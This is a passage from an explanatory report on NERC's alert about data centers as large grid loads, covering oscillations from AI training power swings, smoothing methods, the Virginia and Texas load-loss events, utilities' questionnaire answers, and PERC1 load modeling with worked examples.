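*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models the rhythm of training's power swings as nearly constant during a run but different between runs, depending on the size of the model, the batch of data and the hardware. The grid's natural frequencies also change. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a research review, reports that some are drifting from around 0.5–0.8 Hz toward 0.1–0.3 Hz, where the slower patterns in AI work are strongest. A study done before a site opens could therefore miss a later match between the training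 rhythm and a natural frequency of the grid.

Turbine shafts are a separate concern. Choukse and colleagues describe the measured 0.2–3 Hz swings as close to the shafts' natural frequencies, but by their figures those frequencies begin at about 7 Hz. The swings' weaker, higher-frequency components can reach that range. A square wave that repeats once a second has a 7 Hz component one-seventh as strong as its main one, or about 9 MW for the same 100 MW swing. Real swings change less abruptly, which would weaken that component further.

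Even a small push can contribute to damage in a shaft because metal fatigue accumulates, and a four-second rhythm repeats 21,600 times a day. NERC's white paper includes calculations of the torque in a steam turbine near two proposed electric arc furnaces, which melt steel and, like AI training, have rapidly changing demand. The torque kept pulsating when the furnace's fluctuations matched a natural frequency of the shaft, but little remained after the initial disturbance when they didn't. Resonance broke generator shafts at the Mohave power plant in the 1970s, though those shafts resonated with the electrical network rather than with a customer's demand.

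Neighbors may also notice changes in voltage. If the example site's reactive power swings by 30 Mvar along with its demand, the voltage changes by 0.25% at the 12,000 MVA substation from the previous section. At a substation one-sixth as strong, it would change by 1.5%, enough to make lamps flicker visibly. NERC has published a recording of a data center whose demand suddenly doubled, causing flicker for others. But Eubanks, an engineer on the staff of Missouri's utility commission, testified that NERC's task force ranked voltage fluctuations as a low priority for the bulk power system.

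### What engineers have observed and what they have simulated

The clearest example of a wide-area forced oscillation came from a power plant. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida produced power swings of about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz. They spread across the Eastern Interconnection, and power flows in New England oscillated by up to 50 MW. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes, until the unit was out of service. NERC received no reports of damage or outages.

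At the same location, the example site would cause an oscillation of about 16 MW in New England if the grid responded in proportion. To match the 2019 event, the site's demand would have to swing by about 310 MW, or about 160 MW if NERC measured the 200 MW from peak to trough. The largest training campuses could plausibly swing that much if their demand weren't smoothed, though matching the location and frequency exactly would be an unlucky coincidence. The 2019 event suggests that a grid can survive an oscillation of this size, at least if it is otherwise healthy.

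Data centers and cryptocurrency mines have caused oscillations too, but the incidents in NERC's white paper and in its May 2026 guideline came from control problems and not from the rhythm of training:

- In 2023, power electronics at a large data center disturbed the grid once a second. Each disturbance set off a brief oscillation at 11 Hz. The white paper places the site in the Midwest but cites a case study of Dominion, the Virginia utility.
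- On Dominion's network, the input stages of data centers' UPS units interacted and produced oscillations. The research that NERC cites puts one case at 14.7 Hz.
- The mine that cut its demand by 298 MW had been oscillating by about 25 MW after a telecommunications failure upset its controls. The operator ordered the reduction to deal with this.

Choukse and colleagues write that the danger is "not theoretical" and that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing. They cite a 2019 NERC document for this, the same one they cite for the Florida incident, which a generator caused. Their measurements are good evidence that training demand swings at frequencies that can cause problems for the grid, but not that it has already set off a wide-area oscillation.

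Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated training and fine-tuning demand on simplified versions of the western and northeastern grids, and found that the fluctuations could amplify local and region-to-region oscillations. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a mathematical method for finding the most sensitive locations and for studying several sites at once. Four sites like the one in the example would produce a combined fluctuation of 256 MW if they were exactly in step, but typically about 128 MW if their timing were unrelated. A single training run spread over several sites would keep them in step, while separate runs have no reason to align.

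NERC seems to have become more certain that the risk is serious. In July 2025 it wrote that the reliability risks of forced oscillations "are not always well defined". By early 2026, a NERC white paper rated the power swings of AI training as a "high likelihood, high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. The white paper was probably *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC's guideline then named AI data centers alongside arc furnaces as possible sources of forced oscillations, and advised planners to study the risk before such sites start up. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* attributes this point to the May alert, but the alert mentions power oscillations only in a footnote. The alert does tell planners to ask about ramp rates and what a site will be used for.

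### How to smooth the demand, and what it costs

Software can fill the pauses with calculations that serve only to use power. Microsoft's version, Firefly, monitors each GPU and starts multiplying matrices when activity falls. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many processor cores to read the GPUs' activity every millisecond. A fault in the filler program could crash the training job. The method also requires close cooperation between a cloud company and the customer training the model.

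Meta found its power monitoring too slow for this approach, so it runs the filler work all the time. The program times its own instructions and yields when they slow down, which indicates that training needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that it can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Across all 83,000 GPUs, that would be up to 66 MW used to keep demand level. In their measurements from a full-scale training cluster, the swings caused by training disappeared.

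NVIDIA has also built power smoothing into its newer chips. GB200 operators can limit how fast power rises and falls, set a minimum level during training, and choose how long the chip stays at that level after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real hardware with an artificial on-off workload and a minimum of 65% of rated power. They then simulated a 90% minimum using the power recorded from the real training job, and energy use rose by 10.5%. For a job averaging 100 MW, that is about 22,700 megawatt-hours over 90 days, or $1.4 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. This is small compared with the cost of the chips. The extra power fills the dips without raising the peak, so it needn't reduce the number of chips a site can run.

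However, the chip feature's minimum can't exceed 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can vary by at least 20% of the rating. The feature alone wouldn't be enough for a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. Estimates of how long the feature lasts also differ. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, which presents the company's own software alternative, gives it a life of one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call its expected life "reasonable" compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say that real use will give a better estimate.

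Batteries or capacitors avoid most of the waste because they charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while the GPUs compute. Choukse and colleagues favor placing them in the racks, where they also shield the rest of the site's equipment from the swings. To hold the example site at a steady 150 MW, storage must supply 50 MW for two seconds and then recharge, which takes only about 28 kilowatt-hours per swing. The start and end of a run require far more energy. If the site stops computing at 200 MW and the utility lets its demand fall by only 10 MW a minute, storage would have to absorb about 33,000 kilowatt-hours over 20 minutes. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using storage for the repeated swings and the chips' own controls for the long ramps. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a similar combination of power limits, energy storage and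 deliberate power use in its next generation of chips.

A developer could also change the rhythm of training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) proposes checking a job for resonance before it starts. In the example above, lengthening the step from four seconds to five cut the gain by nearly three-quarters, but it would make training take 25% longer, so a developer would have good reason to prefer filler work or batteries. Training methods that don't make the chips wait for one another would remove the common rhythm, but Choukse and colleagues say these methods can make the model less accurate or slower to learn.

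If an oscillation begins anyway, operators have a harder choice than they had in Florida, because disconnecting a large training site would stop its swings but also remove hundreds of megawatts of demand at once. Choukse and colleagues suggest a monitoring system that first slows the GPUs and disconnects equipment only if that fails. NERC's guideline also suggests that when the grid's own damping is weak, operators ask sites to postpone work that causes swings.

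## What had gone wrong before the alert, and how ready were grid companies?

NERC based its case for the alert mainly on sudden losses of load, for which engineers have much better records than they do for oscillations. In Virginia and Texas, data centers and cryptocurrency mines repeatedly dropped off the grid after routine faults. NERC then asked grid companies how they handled such customers and found that most were not doing what it had recommended.

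### The Virginia event of July 10, 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. An arrester normally blocks current and conducts only to divert a voltage surge to the ground. This failure left a permanent short circuit, so voltage dipped again each time the breakers reconnected the line. NERC published the full sequence in its January 2025 incident review.

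| Dip | Time after the first dip | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 42 ms | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms | Breakers at both ends of the line reclose together |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms | End A recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms | End B recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms | End A recloses for the last time |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms | End B recloses for the last time |

Together the dips lasted about a third of a second. About 1,260 MW of the roughly 1,500 MW lost disconnected at the third dip, which triggered the dip counters, and stayed off for hours. Bauer's *Data Center Load Loss* (2025) reports about 60 load points, but several may be on one campus, so the number of data centers may have been smaller.

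The loss surprised operators, and PJM and Dominion had to work out that data centers had moved to backup generators. Katelynn Vance, a planning manager at Dominion, explained in February at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) that the voltage had meanwhile risen by about 10 kV. Operators switched off nine capacitor banks within seven minutes to lower the voltage. Two nearby static var compensators, which adjust reactive power automatically, absorbed about 120 Mvar each. The frequency took about four minutes to settle back to 60 Hz.

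NERC judged that neither voltage nor frequency had risen far enough to endanger the grid, but it worried about what would happen as data centers kept growing. The review advised transmission companies to require models of how large customers respond to disturbances, to study how much load a fault could remove, and to watch for load losses that coincide with faults. It also listed questions NERC still had to resolve, including whether large loads should be on its registry and how to define a "large load". The lack of a common definition later made the companies' answers harder to interpret.

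### Further events in Virginia

A similar loss followed on February 17, 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, as does ERCOT engineer Eric Meier in a list he compiled that May, which CIGRE USNC published. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*, a slide presentation, gives 1,800 MW. PJM's figure is more credible because Vance put each of Dominion's events between July 2024 and February 2026 at 500 to 1,700 MW.

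Vance described a common pattern. In every case, a line in Northern Virginia locked out, meaning that its breakers stopped trying to reclose and the line stayed off. The utility's protection worked as designed, and the loss of load affected between 18 and 40 substations. Some of the faults were outside "data center alley", the dense cluster in Loudoun County.

After the first two events, the load took more than three hours to return. The February 2025 loss was probably the second of these. In later events, most of the load came back within about 1 to 15 minutes. The faster return could reflect new settings or a different mix of sites near the later faults. It only partly helped the grid, because power plants adjust their output within minutes.

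Some data centers stayed on the grid throughout. Dominion found that distance from the fault did not explain which ones stayed connected, and that one company's sites could respond differently to similar dips. Vance attributed some of these differences to facility design. This suggests that at least some equipment already in use could ride through such faults.

Dominion could investigate this only because it had recording meters at the connection points of 51 data centers. Its substation meters covered the whole transmission network but could not isolate one customer's behavior. Even with the meters at connection points, engineers needed many meetings with customers to understand the responses, and sometimes struggled to work out which substation had been feeding a site. Dominion now requires customers above 50 MW to install such meters and to ride through six dips of 50–70 milliseconds,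 the same number as in the July 2024 sequence, without a long-term transfer to generators.

### Cryptocurrency mines in Texas

Texas has had many such events, most of them involving cryptocurrency mines. NERC published a review of them in January 2026. According to Wharton's summary for PJM, *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews* (2026), ERCOT had experienced 26 losses of load after normally cleared faults, in which consumption fell by 17% to 95%. A chart from the review covers January 2023 to September 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Report Discusses Crypto Ride-through in Texas* (2026). If all 26 events fall in that period, Texas averaged one every five or six weeks.

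Crypto mines usually have no UPS or backup generators, so they stop when the voltage dips. Many disconnected when the voltage fell to around 0.7 p.u. Planners who assumed that mines followed the ITIC curve would have expected many of them to stay connected through such brief dips.

Davies (2026), in *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned*, an article for the engineering consultancy TRC, explains several ways in which a dip can shut down a mine. The computers' power supplies try to draw constant power. Since power is voltage times current, the current has to rise as the voltage falls:

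current (p.u.) = power (p.u.) / voltage (p.u.)

At 0.7 p.u. voltage (70% of nominal), a power supply that kept drawing its full power would need 1 / 0.7, or about 143%, of its normal current. On a heavily loaded circuit, this can trip the mine's overcurrent protection.

Faults on a single phase cause another problem. The grid delivers power in three phases, and when their currents are equal, they largely cancel in the neutral wire, their shared return path. If the voltage sags on only one phase, the currents become unequal and the difference flows through the neutral. A relay that monitors this wire can treat the imbalance as a short circuit and disconnect the whole site. Some cooling systems were even more sensitive, with motor drives set to trip at 0.96 p.u., a voltage dip of only 4%.

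Some of these faults have fairly simple remedies. Owners can change cooling settings, use relays that distinguish a true ground fault from an imbalance, and choose transformer windings that soften a single-phase dip. But according to Wharton's summary, these changes are unlikely to help when a fault affects more than one phase.

A mine also restarts more gradually than a data center, because its power supplies have to stabilize, its computers have to boot and load the mining software, and its cooling has to return to normal. This can take a few minutes or much longer, and a gradual return is easier on the grid than a sudden jump in demand. Mine owners also have some incentive to fix the problem, because a mine earns nothing while it is off, whereas a data center keeps working on its batteries.

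Sites other than mines also caused some events. Patrick Gravois, an ERCOT engineer, showed the February conference a list of events since 2023. Three involved a single industrial site with electronic motor drives, one involved both oil and gas sites and mines, and the rest involved only mines. An earlier list, in Gravois (2024), *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, included eight events at a single large load on the Texas coast. Three events on that earlier list followed either several three-phase faults or a fault that was seriously delayed in clearing. These conditions are harsher than the routine faults in NERC's review.

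Meier's May 2025 list also includes a loss of about 1,500 MW in Texas, separate from the trips of mines. The losses listed outside Virginia and Texas were smaller. Faults tripped data centers of 68 and 80 MW on the utility AEP's network, and the Irish grid operator EirGrid had three events, the largest of 321 MW.

Opinions differ on how serious these events were. In September 2025, NERC cited multiple events of more than 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025. Meier's list, from four months earlier, has three of about 1,500 MW. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, NERC's regional organization for Texas, called the problem an important emerging risk but described the signs of it in Texas as "faint signals". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the events had caused little harm so far but operators had not seen them coming.

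### What NERC asked grid companies

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first Virginia event. On September 9, 2025, it issued its Level 2 alert, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations*. The alert went to eight classes of company, six of which later received the Level 3 alert. The other two were Distribution Providers, which run local lines, and Resource Planners, which check that there will be enough generation.

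NERC made five recommendations. It advised Transmission Owners to set performance criteria for large loads and require high-speed recorders, to test new facilities in stages as they grow, and to set up operating and communication procedures. It advised planners to build a study process based on accurate models and to include large loads in their demand forecasts. As with the later alert, companies faced no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

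The questionnaire had 105 questions, divided among the classes, and companies had until January 28, 2026, to answer. These are some of the most revealing questions:

| Subject | What NERC asked | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Do you have large loads whose behavior in a disturbance is unknown? | Planners |
| Studies | What is the most load that the worst single failure could remove? | Planners |
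| Commissioning | Do you have a process to ensure that large loads are ready to operate? | Transmission Owners and Distribution Providers |
| Operations | Do you limit how much load a single disturbance may disconnect or reconnect? | Operators |
| Reserves | Do your studies include changes in demand within a minute? | Resource Planners |

NERC also asked Transmission Owners and Distribution Providers for a worksheet of their existing and expected large loads, along with computer models of them.

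### What the companies answered

NERC published an aggregated report on the answers in March 2026. Most companies had not met the recommendations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC: Large Load Responses Show Action Needed from ERO* (2026). In the Level 3 alert, NERC contrasted this lack of preparation with companies' long experience with conventional customers, in a passage quoted in Industrial Info Resources' *NERC Issues Heightened Alert over Data Center Loads on US Power System*.

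In *NERC Large Load Actions*, NERC's chief engineer, Lauby (2026), listed the main gaps. Companies lacked specific procedures for modeling large loads, bringing them into service, preparing to operate with them, and short- and long-term planning. They did not coordinate protection settings for large loads with the Transmission Owners and Distribution Providers. They also tended to wait for or work through another organization, usually the regional grid operator.

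The lack of coordination on protection is especially worrying because it caused most of the July 2024 loss. NERC had explained this publicly a year before the answers were due, but that evidently wasn't enough to make coordination standard practice.

*Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, Felter's article for MRO, adds that grid companies generally lacked direct communication with the owners and operators of large loads. This makes the other gaps harder to close, because a utility needs the owner's help to obtain accurate models, agree on design requirements and find out what happened after a disturbance. Companies also recorded little data on how large loads behaved during disturbances. Dominion, for example, could not distinguish one site's response from another's without meters at the connection points.

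These summaries describe the gaps but don't give the number or share of companies that had each one. They support the conclusion that weak preparation was common, but not a precise ranking of the problems.

### Why the demand forecasts are uncertain

NERC also collected companies' forecasts of demand from large loads at the end of 2028 and 2030. In an April 2026 draft of the Level 3 alert, NERC wrote that the answers showed computational loads "could increase exponentially in the next four years". But in the aggregated report, it warned that the forecasts were uncertain because companies used different definitions of "large load" and "forecast".

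NERC told each company to use its own formal definition of a large load, or NERC's if it had none. NERC's definition has no size threshold, though its worksheet used 20 MW where a company's definition gave no size. ERCOT's threshold is 75 MW, so a utility that used it would leave out a 50 MW data center that its neighbor might include.

The choice of which projects to include in a forecast can make an even larger difference. In February 2026, Gravois reported 5,728 MW of large loads operating after passing through ERCOT's connection process. Another 3,058 MW had approval to start but were not yet operating, and 14,123 MW had only approved planning studies. A cautious forecaster might count only the first two groups, which total 8,786 MW. Counting all three gives 22,909 MW, or 2.6 times as much.

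Approved capacity also differs from actual consumption. In an update to the ERCOT event list, Gravois (2025) reported that sites with approval to start had a combined capacity of 6,779 MW, but their highest simultaneous consumption had been 3,352 MW, about half as much. Some had probably not yet reached full size. A forecast based on approved capacity could therefore be far too high for a given year even if every project went ahead.

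Growth could still be large. Matt Twardy, a planner at the utility Xcel Energy, told the conference that Xcel's Colorado company had a peak demand of about 8,830 MW in summer 2025 and was studying, or preparing to study, 13,800 MW of large loads. Even if most of those projects are never built, the rest could change the network considerably. The companies' forecasts are good evidence of how much demand they might have to prepare for, but weaker evidence of how much will arrive.

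### How far to trust the answers

The questionnaire is better evidence that companies lacked procedures than that their procedures worked. Companies had little reason to report gaps that didn't exist, but those that answered "yes" could decide for themselves what counted as "clear" performance criteria. NERC could check some of the answers because it asked for evidence, including the relevant text of connection requirements and the models themselves, but a written requirement doesn't prove that a data center will meet it during a fault.

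A Transmission Owner that answered "no" to having clear criteria skipped the next 15 questions on the form, including those on voltage ride-through and recording equipment. NERC therefore collected the least detail from some of the least prepared companies, though it still asked them whether they planned to make changes within two years.

A count of companies doesn't measure the danger to the grid, because it treats a small utility with no data centers the same as a large one with thousands of megawatts of them, where a missing procedure matters far more. Some companies may have answered "no" because their regional grid operator did the work, which could be sensible if the operator had the necessary data and someone still coordinated the protection settings.

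Evidence from the February conference supports the general finding, at least for smaller utilities. Kevin Conway of the Western Power Pool, an association of power companies, said that in his own experience many small utilities were unprepared for requests to connect large loads, which could exceed all of their existing demand. He said staff might hear of a project second-hand, and the company might sign an agreement before its operations and compliance teams could comment. Once it had signed, the utility could threaten to disconnect a customer that performed badly, but this was rarely practical.

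The conference also showed that some companies were improving. Twardy said Xcel's information requirements for new large loads were "strongly based" on the Level 2 alert. Dominion was updating its connection requirements every six months. The questionnaire covered practices only up to January 2026, so some companies had probably closed gaps before the Level 3 alert. However, Xcel and Dominion are large companies that already faced heavy demand from data centers, so their progress is weak evidence about the rest.

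### From the answers to the Level 3 alert

In January 2026, as the answers fell due, NERC wrote that it would use them to evaluate whether it needed a Level 3 alert. After the aggregated report came out, NERC concluded that it did, and it issued the alert about 14 weeks after the deadline for the answers. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents community-owned utilities, NERC reasoned that an alert could start reducing the risk right away while the slower work on registration and standards continued.

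Jack Gibfried, a NERC engineer, told the February conference that existing standards and processes were inadequate for large loads. The gaps included ride-through, limits on oscillations, and studies of what happens when several large loads disconnect together.

The Level 2 alert had covered all large loads, including factories, arc furnaces and hydrogen plants, but the new Level 3 alert covered only computational loads. That includes the kind of load involved in the largest Virginia losses and most of the Texas events, but leaves out the industrial sites on ERCOT's list, which had also dropped off the grid after faults.

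Data center developers had already raised a similar objection in Texas, where ERCOT was proposing ride-through rules for computational loads alone. Gravois answered that these loads were growing quickly and were much more sensitive to voltage than most other large customers, though he made an exception for some sites with electronic motor drives. ERCOT planned to propose rules for other large loads later.

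## What does the alert ask grid companies to do?

The seven Essential Actions cover every stage of a data center's connection to the grid, from the initial application to changes made years after the center opens. Companies only have to report on the actions, but NERC described them in enough detail to show how it thinks a grid company should handle a data center.

| Essential Action | Who acts | Weakness it addresses |
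|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data and model each site | Transmission Planners and Planning Coordinators, with Transmission Owners | Planners did not know how sites respond to a voltage dip |
| 2. Study limits and combined losses | Transmission Planners and Planning Coordinators | Studies did not predict that many sites would leave together |
| 3. Widen the definition of a "qualified change" | Planning Coordinators | Sites can change after approval without a new study |
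| 4. Test sites before they open | Transmission Owners | A finished site may not behave like its model |
| 5. Keep load connected through routine faults | Transmission Planners and Planning Coordinators, with Transmission Owners | Nobody coordinated the utility's protection with the customer's |
| 6. Install fault recorders | Transmission Owners | Utilities had few recordings of individual sites |
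| 7. Set up direct communication | Transmission Operators, Balancing Authorities and Reliability Coordinators | Operators had to work out for themselves where the load had gone |

Suppose a developer applies to connect a 300 MW campus at 230 kV. At full load, its servers draw 240 MW, and its cooling and other equipment draw 60 MW. Actions 1, 2 and 5 apply while engineers study the project, Action 4 when it opens, Actions 6 and 7 while it runs, and Action 3 whenever it changes.

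### What planners need to know about the campus

Under Action 1, the planners list the data they need, and the Transmission Owner makes the list part of its conditions for connecting. For the campus, the list would include:

- the lowest and highest demand in each season, the power factor, and a forecast for later years if the site will grow
- the settings of the UPS equipment, and the voltages and times at which relays disconnect and reconnect the site
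- the share of demand that goes to IT equipment at different levels of load
- the fastest rise and fall in demand, in megawatts per minute
- any on-site generation, and when the site will use it
- the site's purpose, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it has several

Data center engineers already track the IT share with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which is total power divided by IT power. The campus has a ratio of 300 / 240 = 1.25, so IT equipment uses 80% of its power. NERC asked planners to model the IT equipment separately from the cooling because servers and cooling motors react differently to a voltage dip.

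The ramp rate is of limited use for AI training because it depends on the time interval used to measure it. The training site in the earlier example alternated between 200 MW and 100 MW every two seconds. If its owner compared average demand from one minute to the next, the reported ramp rate would be close to zero. If the owner measured a 100 MW drop that took 0.2 seconds, the rate would be 30,000 MW per minute. Neither figure includes the frequency of the swings, which determines whether they resonate with the grid, so a planner studying oscillations has to ask for more than the ramp rate.

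Some developers plan to connect data centers at existing power plants instead of directly to the transmission network. The alert covers those sites too, and NERC asked Transmission Owners to write suitable requirements for them. But NERC did not send the alert to the companies that own power plants or ask them to do anything, so a Transmission Owner has to apply its requirements to the data center through a company with no instructions from NERC.

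### How the PERC1 model works

The data go into a computer model of the site. NERC asked planners to use PERC1, or a model at least as capable, because the models they had been using did not match how data centers behave. Slides from WECC (2024), NERC's regional organization for western North America, compared a typical data center model with recordings of a real site during a voltage dip. The model's prediction did not match the recordings, and the engineers were already considering replacing it with a model of electric-vehicle chargers.

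PERC1 grew out of that charger model, which the Electric Power Research Institute introduced in 2022. PowerWorld (2026), which makes grid simulation software, calls PERC1 "very generic" and says it represents a load's effect on the transmission network, not all the details of the load. Three days after the alert, Dmitry Kosterev of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, told western planners that their current data center model was "no longer adequate" for voltage dips (Kosterev (2026), in *Using PERC1 Model For Modeling Large Data Centers*).

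The part of PERC1 that matters most here is a simple set of rules, which Odunlami and Netto (2026), in *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers*, set out in full:

1. If the voltage stays below a threshold V_cease for long enough, a fraction F_cease of the load stops drawing power from the grid. The rest rides through.
2. Once the voltage has stayed above a second threshold, V_recon, for a set time, some of the lost load begins to return. It ramps up steadily over another set time.
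3. A fraction F_recon of the lost load returns in this way. The remainder stays off until staff reconnect it by hand, which the model does not simulate.

The share of the load on the grid therefore falls from 1 to 1 − F_cease, and later rises to

1 − F_cease + F_cease × F_recon

Kosterev gives typical values of about 0.7 p.u. for V_cease and 0.9 p.u. for V_recon. The load typically leaves the grid in less than one cycle, waits about 4 to 10 seconds after the voltage recovers, and then takes roughly 10 to 15 seconds to return.

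The example below uses illustrative settings to show how the campus responds to a deep dip of 50 milliseconds. For the servers, F_cease is 0.9 and F_recon is 0.75, with a wait of 6 seconds and a ramp of 12 seconds. The example also assumes that the cooling motors drop out during the dip and restart within a few seconds.

| Time after the dip begins | Servers on the grid | Cooling and other equipment | Total |
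|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 240 MW | 60 MW | 300 MW |
| 0.1 seconds | 24 MW | 0 MW | 24 MW |
| 5 seconds | 24 MW | 60 MW | 84 MW |
| 20 seconds | 186 MW | 60 MW | 246 MW |

The last 54 MW stays on backup power until staff switch it back. A traditional model, in which demand depends only on the present voltage, would show the campus back at 300 MW within a tenth of a second.

How to model cooling is less settled. Odunlami and Netto count it among the load that rides through a voltage dip. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 100 MW site with the same 80/20 split as the campus. In that simulation, the cooling motors disconnected during a deep voltage dip and drew a burst of power when they reconnected. One of Kosterev's example setups uses PERC1 for the whole data center, including cooling. This setup is quick to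 build, but it leaves out the burst and does not provide the separate models that NERC asked for.

### Where PERC1 can mislead

PERC1 does not count repeated dips, at least as Odunlami and Netto describe it. The share of the load that needs manual reconnection disconnects at the first dip, and the share that reconnects automatically returns after every dip. In July 2024, most of the lasting loss came at the third dip. If the campus had a three-dip counter, a similar sequence could leave all 240 MW of its servers on diesel generators, while PERC1 with the settings above would show 186 MW of them back on the grid.

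Planners can work around this by adding the counter alongside PERC1, since NERC asked them to represent the relays and controls that switch a site to and from backup power, either inside the equipment model or in a separate one. That only works if the customer discloses that a counter exists. A planner who doesn't know whether there is one could set F_recon to zero for any fault that involves several reclosing attempts.

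Another weakness comes from the way PERC1 handles the grid's three phases. It belongs to a family of models that use a single "positive-sequence" voltage, which represents the balanced part of all three. If one phase falls to 0.3 p.u. and the others stay at 1.0, and their timing doesn't shift, the positive-sequence voltage is

(0.3 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 0.77 p.u.

That is above the usual 0.7 threshold, so the model would keep the campus on the grid. A real UPS that monitors each phase would measure 0.3 p.u. and switch to its battery. Single-phase faults are common, and they tripped several of the mines in Texas. Where this difference matters, planners need the more detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations, which calculate the waveform on each phase. NERC calls PERC1 a minimum, so its wording allows for this.

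There is still little evidence that the model fits real sites. The EMT paper found that PERC1 agreed well with its detailed simulation, but agreement between two simulations is weak evidence about an actual building. Lu, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration*, point out that engineers typically don't calibrate physics-based data center models to actual sites. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review that grades the evidence for different models, rates PERC1 lower on forced oscillations than on disconnection and return, which makes sense because the model's main rules concern what happens after a dip.

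Even so, NERC was right to prefer PERC1 to the old models, because a model that reconnects the load too soon, or not at all, is more useful for studying a sudden loss of load than one in which the load never disconnects. NERC (2026) has also drafted a technical reference that includes PERC1 settings for UPS equipment, based on inquiries to manufacturers and data center operators. A successor, PERC2, is meant to represent the newer ride-through requirements, and NERC's working group on load modeling had its specification up for endorsement in July 2026.

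### How much load the area can carry, and how much it can lose

With a model of the campus in hand, planners can run the studies in Action 2. They first ask how much more demand the area can carry before its voltage or frequency becomes unstable. For voltage, a common method is to raise the demand P step by step in a simulation and record the voltage V until no stable solution exists. In the simplest case, one idealized line supplies a load that draws constant power, with no capacitors to help. The result is

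V² = (1 + √(1 − 4 × (P / S)²)) / 2

where V is in per unit and S is the short-circuit strength at the site. The formula has no solution once P exceeds S / 2, which is the most that the line can deliver.

Suppose the developer has chosen a rural substation with a short-circuit strength of 1,000 MVA. The limit there is 500 MW, and at 300 MW the voltage is about 0.95 p.u., which looks acceptable. But if another line fails and the strength falls to 650 MVA, the limit drops to 325 MW and the campus's voltage to 0.83 p.u. NERC's example of a relay that planners should model disconnects a site after 30 seconds at 0.85 p.u. With such a relay, the campus would disconnect half a minute after the other line failed, even though the utility had cleared the fault long before. The planner could ask for capacitor banks or another line, or limit the size of the campus's first stage.

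Planners then have to find the faults that could make many data centers drop load at once. Based on the table above, the campus would drop 276 MW of its 300 MW load immediately after a deep voltage dip. If the same dip reached other data centers with similar equipment drawing a combined 900 MW, they would drop about 830 MW. The total loss would be about 1,100 MW, even though no site's own connection study would look alarming.

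Planning software uses contingency files, which list what goes out of service with each fault. These files have traditionally listed mostly lines, transformers and generators. NERC asked planners to add data centers' demand wherever its loss is credible and would break their planning criteria, in every study where the fault is relevant. The request explicitly includes cuts in demand made by customers' own equipment. NERC also asked planners to share the size of the loss with Balancing Authorities, which have to absorb the surplus power, and with Resource Planners, who did not receive this alert.

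This is probably the most valuable of the seven actions for a utility that already serves data centers. A planner can do it without the customer's permission by assuming the worst case for any settings the customer hasn't shared.

### Which losses of load count

Action 5 contains the alert's only firm performance target. Planners and Transmission Owners should study the network, and correct it where necessary, so that a normally cleared fault causes no "non-consequential" loss of firm load at a data center. Firm load is demand that a utility has undertaken to serve without interruption. The target excludes faults on a substation's busbars, the conductors that join several lines.

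The meaning of "non-consequential" is easiest to see at the campus:

- A tree falls on the only line to the campus, and the breakers isolate it. The campus loses power as a direct consequence of removing the faulty equipment. This is a consequential loss, which the target allows.
- A tree falls on a different line, and one of the utility's relays wrongly disconnects the healthy line to the campus. This is a non-consequential loss, which the target forbids.
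- A tree falls on a different line, the voltage dips, and the campus's own UPS units switch to their batteries. The utility has not disconnected anyone. NERC calls this a customer-initiated load reduction and excludes it from the target.

The last case happened in Virginia in July 2024, so a utility could fully meet the target and still have an identical event.

The exclusion was already in NERC's glossary, which leaves load that a customer's equipment disconnects out of the definition of non-consequential loss. The planning standard TPL-001 relies on that definition. The exclusion is reasonable because a utility can correct its own relays but usually has no control over a customer's UPS. It was also harmless when customers' equipment rarely dropped more than a few megawatts at a time.

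NERC tried to address the excluded losses in other ways. In Action 5, it also tells planners to obtain the site's protection settings and check how they respond to normally cleared faults. Transmission Owners should then work with customers, "where possible", to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. Together with Action 2, this means planners should know about a customer-initiated loss and plan for it, but the alert sets no upper limit on its size.

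A June 2026 summary of the alert, *Large Loads Action Plan* (Dharmawardena, 2026), blurs the distinction. The slides, by a NERC engineer, condense Action 5 to "Do not reduce for typically cleared faults", followed by "non-consequentially" in brackets. A reader who doesn't know that term could easily think Action 5 forbids the kind of loss that occurred in Virginia.

Utilities can nonetheless reduce such losses from their own side of the connection. If the campus's counter locks out after three dips in a minute, the utility could make its first reclosing attempt after half a second, as in 2024, and wait more than a minute before the next. The third dip would then come too late to be counted with the first two, though the line could stay out of service longer. The utility has to know the counter's settings to choose the delay.

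### Testing the campus before it opens

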